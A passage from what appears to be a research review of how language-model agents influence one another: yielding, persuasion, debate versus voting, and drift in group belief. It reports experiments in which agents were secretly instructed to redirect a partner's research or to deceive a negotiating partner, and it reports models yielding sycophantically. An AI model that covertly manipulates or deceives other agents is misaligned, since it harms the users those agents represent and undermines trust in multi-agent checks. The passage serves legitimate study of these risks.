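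Researchers can read a model's internal activity without asking it another question, but the reading can miss a disagreement that is known to exist. Ni and Zou first tried to read an agent's preferred answer letter while a coordinator told it to report a different one. The reading they chose ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. *Why2Speak* warns that activity recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written, so it can't confirm that the stated reason existed beforehand. Researchers need to test a probe on known disagreements and also do a matched run without peers, asking the same question at the same point.

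## Which models sway others and which yield

Models differ in how readily they change their answers and in how often their messages change another model's answer. Neither a model's size nor how it behaves on its own has proved a reliable predictor of either trait. In short exchanges, whether a model changes its answer depends more on that model than on the one whose message it reads. On longer tasks, which model does the persuading can matter a great deal.

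### Seven open models in pairs

Laustsen and colleagues made pairs from seven open-weight models: two sizes each of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models judged whether a text was sarcastic and whether its sentiment was positive, and they answered yes-or-no commonsense questions. Each model had a single exchange with a peer that disagreed with it. The influence score runs from 0, when the peer has no effect, to 1, when the model always changes its answer.

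Most scores were above 0.5. The table gives the scores of the four largest models on sarcasm, the hardest of the three tasks.

| Reader | Peer: Gemma-3-27B | Peer: GPT-OSS-20B | Peer: Llama-3.3-70B | Peer: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

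Across all three tasks, average scores varied more among readers (standard deviation 0.19) than among peers (0.10). The pairing matters too, since Gemma's messages moved Qwen four times as far as Llama's did.

Gemma-3-27B yielded the most on every task, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89. After reading a peer's output, it usually gave the peer's label in nearly every run. Although it was easily influenced, it was also persuasive as a peer.

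GPT-OSS-20B was persuasive and hard to move on sarcasm. It moved the other three models by 0.53 to 0.89, and none of them moved it by more than 0.19. It was less stable on the other tasks, where other models moved it by an average of 0.42 on commonsense and 0.65 on sentiment.

A second copy of GPT-OSS-20B moved it much further on sarcasm, by 0.67. Two copies can disagree only on texts that the model labels inconsistently, so the difference might come from the texts rather than the peer. The detailed scores allow a fairer comparison, limited to texts that both models had labeled both ways. On sarcasm, the other models still moved GPT-OSS-20B by only 0.14 to 0.21, so the peer's identity does seem to matter for that task. On sentiment, they moved it by 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.79 for a copy, so most of the difference on that task probably comes from the texts.

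Some of GPT-OSS-20B's influence may come from its explanations, which averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama often just restated its label, as in "Tone implies annoyance or frustration." When the researchers swapped the two models' labels and explanations in the prompt, so that each model saw its own text presented as the other's, both still gave more weight to what GPT-OSS-20B had written. Laustsen and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning is more persuasive. But its explanations were also longer, and longer messages often persuade models regardless of content, so the swap doesn't show that its reasoning was better.

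### Consistency and size

Models that gave more consistent labels when working alone tended to yield more to others. The rank correlation was 0.61, though this is based on only 12 data points, from four models on three tasks. Gemma-3-27B, the easiest model to influence, gave the same label in all ten solo runs for 97.9% of the sarcasm texts.

Consistency is a poor measure of knowledge on this task. Gemma always gave one particular label to 91.6% of the sarcasm texts, although the dataset is split about evenly between the two labels. It was defaulting to that label rather than recognising sarcasm, and a default provides no basis for rejecting a peer's argument.

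Across models, those that answer more consistently are not harder to influence, but the detailed scores suggest that a given model yields more on questions where it is undecided. This fits the finding of Guo and colleagues that models switch more often on questions they answer inconsistently. On commonsense questions that Gemma always answered the same way, it moved GPT-OSS-20B by 0.19 or 0.37, depending on the answer, if GPT-OSS-20B had always given the opposite one. If GPT-OSS-20B had given both answers, the scores were 0.50 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because the researchers rescaled the second pair of scores.

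Size gave no reliable advantage. Larger models had higher average scores as peers, but mainly because copies of large models moved one another further than copies of small models did. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed about sarcasm, the results depended on the family:

| Family | Large model moved the small one by | Small model moved the large one by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (27B and 4B) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
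| Llama (70B and 8B) | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B and 7B) | 0.49 | 0.16 |

These averages can be misleading because they weight rare and common cases equally. Llama-3.1-8B's average of 0.41 includes scores of 0.84 or more for cases where it had always chosen its less usual label, but there were only 27 such texts. On 14,000 texts where it had always chosen its usual label, the larger Llama model never swayed it. The small model therefore yielded almost exclusively to arguments for the label it already favoured.

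The researchers also compared the models' labels with human annotations. Reading a peer's output improved accuracy mostly on sarcasm and generally lowered it on sentiment, which the models already handled well. Pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies, and small readers gained more from large peers than large readers did from small ones. A reader that yields often is therefore not necessarily less accurate.

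### Readers that move away from the peer

Reader models moved away from the peer's label in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment. For some pairs of models, the rate was over 40%. Qwen2.5-72B moved away furthest on all three tasks, especially when it read Llama-3.3-70B's output.

Laustsen and colleagues compare this to the backfire effect in people, who sometimes hold a view more firmly after someone contradicts it. They suggest that a model may treat a peer's poor justification as evidence for its own answer, which would fit the finding that smaller peers caused stronger backfiring.

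Backfiring may also occur because the reader sees its own earlier answer. It can appear only on texts that the reader labels inconsistently when answering alone, because a reader that never gives a label alone cannot become less likely to give it. For Qwen2.5-72B, that was about 5% of the sarcasm texts. Suppose the model calls a text sarcastic in four runs out of ten, and the prompt then shows it one of its "literal" answers next to a peer's "sarcastic". If it now answers "literal" every time, it has moved away from the peer's label, but perhaps only because it saw its own.

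A further test supports this for Qwen. When the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, Llama's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and its backfiring score shrank from −0.58 to −0.03. Removing only the explanations had a similar but smaller effect, with influence at 0.53 and backfiring at −0.09. But removing Llama's earlier answer barely changed its responses to Qwen, so anchoring on an earlier answer can't explain every case of backfiring.

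### Models that reason before answering

Zhao and colleagues also found that the reader matters more than the peer, but in their experiment weaker models yielded more. When models argued over MMLU questions, readers with lower mathematical ability were more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Replacing a strong peer with a weak one had no comparably clear effect.

The difference from the seven-model experiment probably comes from the questions. Zhao and colleagues used only questions that the reader had first answered correctly. A strong model is more likely to be able to explain why its answer is right, and fewer of its right answers are lucky guesses. The sarcasm task included many texts that the reader had mislabelled, and it gave readers of any size few facts to check a peer's argument against.

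Three of the models, Gemini-2.5-flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, could answer with or without thinking first. With thinking, they adopted a wrong answer 3.4 percentage points less often on average, or 10.4 points less often when the persuader was a reasoning model that included its own thinking in its message. o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash with thinking were the most resistant to persuasion. Telling ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less.

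Thinking did not reliably make a model more persuasive when the reader could see only its finished argument. With thinking, the success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about a wrong answer may write a less coherent case for it. Every reader in these tests began with the right answer, so the results can't show whether thinking makes models slower to accept a correction.

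*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reasoning protects a model by letting it check the answer, although the pressure in its experiments came from a user rather than another model. It separates puzzles that a model reliably solves from those it can't. On a set of hard puzzles, models gave in to the user in 11 of 310 conversations about puzzles they could solve, and in 114 of 321 about puzzles they could not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 1 of 80 and 13 of 24.

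With the maximum amount of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the hard puzzles, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. At that setting, neither model adopted the user's answer in any of 1,196 conversations. More reasoning should protect models less on problems that remain too hard for them, or on questions it may not settle, such as whether a remark is sarcastic.

Ranking models by how often they yield is risky for two reasons. First, a single small model can create much of an apparent size effect. Soffer and colleagues measured a conformity rate of 40.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, while none of their other 11 models exceeded 16.9%. Second, models differ in how stable their answers are. In Hao and colleagues' reflection control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers, far fewer than Qwen3-Plus. Without that control, an unstable model could appear easily influenced.

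### Groups of mixed ability

If weak readers yield more than strong ones, a debate between them should spread the strong model's answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the group's majority vote was right before and after two rounds of debate. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

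| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
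| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Debate helped some mixed groups on MMLU and GSM8K but harmed every group on CommonsenseQA. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues argue that a weak agent can disrupt stronger ones even when it is outnumbered.

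The evidence for that claim is mixed. Groups of two GPT agents and one Mistral agent lost 0.4 to 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 6.8 to 8.2 points. But groups of three Llama agents lost 3.4 to 4.4 points with no weaker member, so Mistral accounts for perhaps half of the mixed group's loss. There was also no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, so some of the changes may have come from a second attempt rather than from the other agents.

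The group with one of each model improved by 5.6 points on MMLU but reached only 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. A developer who knew which model was best would have done better to use it alone. Mixed groups are more promising when each model knows something the others don't, but these tests were not designed to measure that.

### Whether smaller models defer to larger ones

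*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports no fixed hierarchy in which weaker models defer to stronger ones, which limits the usefulness of ranking models by ability. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred more often under a condition called answer rotation. The paper concludes that a model's identity may not be the only reason others defer to it, and that system prompts can change the pattern. In the swap of explanations between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, readers likewise responded more to the text than to the model the prompt named as its source.

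Mixing models can make influence more one-sided even when there is no right answer. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) simulates discussions of a neutral topic among agents running on DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large. Groups running a single model converged faster and more predictably than mixed groups, where some models influenced the others much more than the others influenced them.

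### Research agents and negotiators

Most of these exchanges were short, and the peer had no goal of its own. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on longer tasks in which one agent had instructions to influence another. In one setting, two research agents worked on ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They shared files and a forum, and took turns for up to 16 sessions. In the ordinary runs, both agents just did their research. In the others, one agent had a hidden instruction to draw its partner towards a different line of research, which it could do only through its posts and the results it shared.

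A language model then rated how far the partner had moved towards that line of research on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a change of direction. Without the hidden instruction, partners changed direction 0% to 16% of the time, depending on the pair. The instruction raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of 23 pairs and largest, at over 62 points, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence a copy of itself.

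The result depended heavily on the model doing the persuading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced large increases against at least two of the three partner models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or no clear effect. In the seven-model experiment, by contrast, the peer mattered less than the reader. A peer that writes one short explanation has little room for skill, while a research agent can see how its partner responds and try again. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the partner changed direction in 20% of 15 runs that stopped after 8 sessions and in 64% of 207 runs that lasted 16 sessions. Models may also differ in how readily they follow an instruction to persuade, so a small effect doesn't prove a lack of ability.

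A change of direction is not necessarily a loss, since researchers should respond to a colleague's results and the measure doesn't show whether the new line of work was worse. In one of the three scenarios, the partner also began with an open brief to explore several approaches, so it gave up less by narrowing to one of them. Still, such changes were much rarer in the ordinary runs, where the other agent had no hidden goal.

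In the second setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The table shows how often the influencing agent got its preferred time for each model it negotiated with.

| Model on the other side | No instruction to influence | Instructed to persuade | Instructed to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8% | 62% | 84% |

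Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never yielded to persuasion. It usually offered a compromise, which the other agent often refused, and 62% of these negotiations ended without a meeting. Persuasion therefore did not help the influencing agents on average. Their mean score was 0.506, compared with 0.511 in ordinary negotiations, where nearly all pairs agreed on a time acceptable to both users.

The same model yielded readily to a copy of itself in the research setting, so its resistance did not carry over between tasks. It was defending a user's interests in the negotiation, whereas in the research it had good reason to take a partner's findings seriously. Even in the negotiation, it resisted persuasion better than false claims, and deception won the preferred time in about half of its negotiations. In three further settings, one agent needed another's approval for a proposal that there were grounds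 to reject. Instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce each raised the average approval rate.

### Which model should open a collaboration

When agents share a goal, it helps to know which of them should go first. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same maze with different squares hidden, so that neither could see the whole route. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze however they liked. Their score was the share of the shortest route that they completed, so if that route had eight steps and they stopped two steps from the goal, they scored 0.75.

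Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves than when one agent saw both partial maps. The first message explains part of the drop. OpenAI's o3 began by listing every visible square with its coordinates, stating where the coordinates started and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini described its surroundings without proposing a way to refer to locations, so the two agents could mean different squares.

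Two copies of o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 opened and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In one example where GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 adopted its style and planned one move at a time instead of first establishing the whole map. When o3 opened, GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's conventions. Counting changed answers would miss this form of peer influence, because it affects how the agents work before they have an answer to change.

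The researchers then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini replaced it. That message substantially improved the weaker pair's score, although o3 could see only half of the maze and so could not supply the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the two weak agents had already talked. If a strong model is too expensive to use throughout, it seems better to use it at the start.

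The order made no difference for some pairs, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, which scored 0.76 whichever model opened. A pair can also outscore its better model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76, but together they scored 0.86 when Gemini opened.

A good partner also has to resist the other model's mistakes. Grok-3-mini scored between 0.82 and 0.90 when it opened the conversation, whatever its partner. In one exchange, Gemini-2.5-flash wrongly said that a wall blocked the next square. Grok-3-mini replied that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed an open path there, and Gemini checked its map and corrected itself. The odds of any such disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. This makes conversations between copies smoother but may leave more shared errors unchallenged.

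## What repeated exchange does to a group's judgement

Debate can increase the number of agents that support a group's majority answer without changing that answer. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer of three agents on each question at the start, after three rounds of debate, and after the reflection control. They used only questions that had answer options and a reference answer, and for which every response contained a readable answer.

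| Difference in percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy: debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection control | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Accuracy barely improved, while wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all the agents end with the same wrong answer, rose in every model. If two agents start with the same wrong answer and the third switches to it from the right one, the majority answer stays the same but the group becomes unanimously wrong. Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer.

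Debate can make disagreement less useful as a warning of error. If a developer accepted unanimous answers and sent split decisions to a person for checking, fewer of the wrong answers would reach that person after a debate. In a longer test, 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% in the reflection control.

### Effective independent voters

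Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective independent voters. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each agent's score has variance v and each pair of scores has correlation r, the average of three scores has this variance:

variance of the average = v × (1 + 2r) ÷ 3

The average of n independent scores has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives:

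n = 3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The result is 3 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. With r at 0.95, it is 3 ÷ 2.9, or about 1.03.

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate (r between 0.90 and 0.97). After twelve rounds without exchange, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters (r between 0.21 and 0.38). The agents were not fully independent even when they never read one another's answers, which is unsurprising for copies of one model.

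Voting helps less when agents' errors are correlated. If three independent agents are each right on 70% of two-option questions, their majority is right 78.4% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time and all three are wrong the other 30%.

A group can have a low number of effective voters and still give a good answer. If one agent finds a valid proof and the other two accept it, their correctness becomes more correlated and the group improves. The number measures how much the second and third votes add as evidence, so it is most useful alongside the group's accuracy.

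### Debate compared with a vote

In Hao and colleagues' five-agent GPT-4o experiment, agents became more accurate individually after reading one another's reasoning. On the questions where they disagreed, their average accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 42.2% after the reflection control. Their majority vote was no better than after the control, because the exchange corrected it on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

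When an agent abandons a wrong answer to join a correct majority, average individual accuracy rises but the result of the vote stays the same. Debate improves the vote only if it changes which answer has the most support, and in this experiment it changed the winning answer from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong.

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five copies of a model answered each question from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The researchers either took a vote immediately or let the copies debate first, with each one reading all the others' answers. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

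| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Voting did better than debate on average, but not on every benchmark. Qwen scored 85.7% on CommonsenseQA after two rounds of debate and 83.0% with a vote. Its arithmetic score was 67% after five rounds of debate and 99% with a vote, a gap that accounts for about 70% of Qwen's average loss from five-round debate. Part of such losses could come from the protocol's limit of 512 tokens per response. Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28% to 50% of the responses of a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, before the final answer. If the limit also affected the older models, it could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

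Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. Their model treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has read to its counts:

new belief in the right answer = (earlier count for it + right answers read) ÷ (earlier total + answers read)

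An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer. If it reads answers from two peers that are each 60% likely to be right, it sees 1.2 right answers on average, and its average belief becomes (6 + 1.2) ÷ (10 + 2), which is still 60%. Its belief may rise to 67% or fall to 50% in a particular debate, but the gains and losses cancel out over many debates. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The result holds only if the peers' average belief matches the agent's own, as it does for identical copies at the start.

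Voting can amplify a small advantage over chance. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging them, so it describes what happens if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive but doesn't prove that they are. Choi and colleagues did find that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. They then broke the assumption by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. However, the rule requires the answer key, and it would also raise the accuracy of an agent that merely guessed again each round.

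Votes can get worse after a debate because the agents' answers become more correlated while their individual accuracy stays flat. As the agents come to agree, their majority becomes no more accurate than any one of them. Qwen's accuracy after five rounds was 70.5%, close to a single agent's 72.1%. If agents favour the majority more strongly than the theorem assumes, they will instead tend to settle on the answer an early vote would have given. This may be why debate and the first vote were so close in Batra and colleagues' experiment.

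### How small biases could carry a population to a false belief

Researchers have proposed two quite different accounts of what happens in larger groups. The first starts from a classical model of consensus, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. If the weights are balanced, the group's average never changes. For example, if two agents at 20% and 60% each move halfway towards the other, both end at 40%.

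Dhayalkar found that language models don't preserve the average in this way. If every round of exchanges shifts the group's average belief m by a small amount b, then after T rounds:

m(T) = m(0) + T × b

A group's belief in a claim can't go below 0% or above 100%. If it drifts up by 2 points per round, after 30 rounds a group that started at 30% reaches 90%, and one that started at 50% reaches 100%. Given enough rounds, the starting opinions stop mattering, and a group whose belief in a false claim keeps drifting upward comes to believe it.

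To test this, Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds, alongside the simulated groups of 10,000. In each simulated round, every agent read one randomly chosen neighbour's estimate. The table shows the average drift in a pair's belief after one exchange, and whether the simulated groups usually ended up believing false claims.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Groups believed false claims |
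|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.9 points | +24.8 points | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

The two smallest models drifted towards agreement by nearly the same amount whether a claim was true or false. Dhayalkar reasonably interprets this as a tendency to agree rather than a response to evidence.

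The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B are harder to explain. Their average drift on false claims was slightly negative, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated groups came to believe such claims, and their groups of real agents ended at 73% and 79%. A constant negative drift would have moved the groups away from believing them. One possible reason is that the drift figures average over 15 false claims, while the groups discussed only two. A model's drift may also depend on the claim, the wording and the current opinions. With only two claims tested, a different choice could well change which models fail.

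Drift can also be useful. The prompt assigns each agent a starting estimate that the model might not give on its own, so part of the drift may be the model returning to what it learned in training. The real Llama groups' estimates for false claims ended at 14%, while the model's estimates for true claims stayed high. A process that preserved the starting average would have prevented this improvement.

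The shape of the network had little effect on final beliefs. In the simulations, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Among the real groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

This may not hold when some agents set out to persuade others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* simulated five social networks. With a single persuader, 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network moved towards the persuader's position, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. With two opposing persuaders, more agents moved towards the first persuader in the dense network than in the sparser ones. But only one of the five networks was dense, so something else about it could have caused these differences.

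### How right answers could spread

The second account is more encouraging. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) ran groups of 32 agents for eight rounds on competition mathematics problems with two answer options. Each agent first saw the worked solution to a different problem, so that the agents had different expertise. Links between agents were friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt sorted incoming messages by type of link. Every message contained an answer and one reason for it.

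Groups running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B all switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. The starting majority already came from a vote among 32 agents, so this is an improvement over voting that the martingale argument does not predict.

El and colleagues describe the agents with an equation from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. An agent chooses answer A with this probability:

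P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−h)), where h = β × (sum of J × s over its peers) + g

For each peer, s is 1 if the peer chose A and −1 if it chose B, while J is 1 for a friendly link and −1 for an unfriendly one. β is the strength of peer influence, and g is the agent's own leaning. If an agent has four friendly peers, three for A and one for B, the sum is 2. With β at 0.5 and no leaning, h is 1 and the agent chooses A 73% of the time. If it leans towards B, with g at −1.5, that falls to 38%.

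This simple version predicted some models' choices little better than chance. El and colleagues therefore fitted separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links, and then for right and wrong peers. With only the friendly and unfriendly links separated, the equation predicted an agent's next answer with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy fell to 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the first answers. It predicted the next answer about as well in mixed groups of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it is not limited to small models.

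In the fits that separated right from wrong peers, a friendly peer with the right answer had 11% to 17% more pull than one with a wrong answer. An evenly divided group would therefore move towards the right answer, but the advantage is modest. In Qwen, the pulls were 2.04 and 1.78, so if nothing else favoured either side, the right answer would need support from about 47% of friendly peers to win, and 30% would not be enough.

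El and colleagues conclude that correct agents have more influence, but their equation allows another interpretation. For Qwen, a friendly peer's pull averages 1.91, and is 0.13 stronger when the peer is correct and 0.13 weaker when it is wrong. The equation would make the same predictions if every friendly peer pulled with a strength of 1.91 towards its own answer and also pushed the agent by 0.13 towards the right answer, whatever the peer had said. That push could come from persuasive reasoning or from agents working through the problem again. In Hao and colleagues' reflection control, which had no peers, GPT-4o corrected more answers than it spoiled. Running the same mathematics groups without messages would help to separate the two explanations.

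### Why the two accounts differ

The two accounts reach different conclusions, but in both, a small push repeated over many exchanges determines the group's final judgement. The push was towards the right answer on mathematics problems, and towards agreement when some models made false claims.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the direction of the effect. An agent can check a solution to a mathematics problem, but it judges a common myth mostly from memory. El's agents gave reasons, and each had seen a different worked solution, while Dhayalkar's gave only a number. Dhayalkar also asked how likely a statement was to be true, so a tendency to say yes would raise belief in every claim. That tendency would have less effect on a choice between two answers labelled A and B.

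Exchange may be especially useful when agents have different expertise. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, the agents scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. Without roles, the same model gained less from debate on those questions, scoring 80.5% with debate and 79.4% with a vote. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they fit the idea that exchange is more useful when agents don't all start from the same information.

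A direct comparison would use the same models and claims in groups that share reasons and groups that do not. It should also include the negation of each claim. If a group ended up believing both that goldfish have a three-second memory and that they do not, it would be agreeing with whatever the prompt stated. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* takes this precaution in five-round discussions between two agents, asking each agent about a statement and its negation after every round.

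### Questions without a right answer

On questions of opinion, a group can settle on a position simply because most of its members held it at the start. De Marzo and colleagues studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and showed each agent only a list of the others' choices.

Groups of 50 Gemma-3-27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups moved to each position. When 45 did, virtually all groups stayed with biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always ended with renewable energy, whatever the starting majority.

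The S-shaped formula they fitted to the agents' choices explains the difference. The group's balance of opinion m, which runs from −1 to 1, is stable where the agents' next choices would on average reproduce it:

m = tanh(β × (m + h))

Here β is the strength of majority-following and h is the model's bias towards the first opinion. Suppose β is 2, h is 0.2 and the group starts at −0.9, so that nearly everyone holds the second opinion. The formula gives −0.89, so the group hardly moves. If h is 0.4, it gives −0.76, then −0.62 and −0.41 on the next two steps, and the group eventually crosses to the first opinion. With β at 2, the bias must exceed about 0.27 for this group to cross, and a weaker bias can leave it stuck on the side its members would not otherwise favour.

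By this test, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma-3-27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group departs from the position it reaches from an even start. That position is not necessarily the better one. The agents also had almost no information except the list, and most real discussions would give them more.

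A temporary majority can have a lasting effect. A group of 50 agents kept its new opinion after 35 agents that always chose "biological sex classification" were added and later removed. On the topic of energy, even 225 agents with a fixed answer produced only a temporary change. In Dhayalkar's simulations, fixing 10% of agents at a 95% belief moved the final average by at most 15 points and mostly prevented agreement. The committed minority may have had less influence there because agents read one neighbour at a time and so never saw a majority.

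Agents that can choose whom to follow may not reach a consensus. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents running mainly on ChatGPT formed their own social networks while discussing political issues. They clustered with like-minded agents and divided into opposing camps.

A group's size can also change its choice. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for picking the same word. Each agent saw only its own recent exchanges. Some populations settled on a word that their members tended not to choose when acting alone, and others developed a preference that no single agent had shown. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

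A group's opinions can shift even when its members start out agreeing. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, told two agents to hold the same strong view on one of eight US political topics and let them exchange 20 messages. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Pairs told to be conservative often produced liberal messages, and the reverse was much rarer. When agents using a Mixtral model discussed climate change, they produced messages opposing their assigned view in 92% of conservative conversations and in none of the liberal ones. A questionnaire about the agents' views revealed little of this, because most of them answered as instructed.

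Sycophancy can't easily explain the first shift, since the other agent still held the original view, but it could explain why a second agent followed. The method may exaggerate how far opinions moved. A language model classified each message, and the software rewrote the agent's instructions to match the classified opinion, so one unusual or misclassified message could change the rest of the conversation. A second classifier gave the same result for the Mixtral conversations that shifted towards liberal views, but it also detected shifts towards conservative views in 30% of the liberal conversations, where the first had detected none. The experiment also doesn't show that the exchange caused the shifts, because an agent writing ten messages alone might drift just as far from its instructions.

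The direction of drift varies between experiments. When El and colleagues gave their agents profiles of real people and asked them about political statements, group opinion moved to the right in three of the four models. Those groups started with mixed views, and the experiment used different models and questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer couldn't predict from either one which way a new group of agents would drift.

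## Whether harmful influence can be reduced without losing helpful correction

Peers cannot mislead a model that never changes its answer, but they cannot correct it either. A remedy for harmful influence could therefore succeed in tests where every peer is wrong while making the model worse at working with others.

### Prompts that ask for independence

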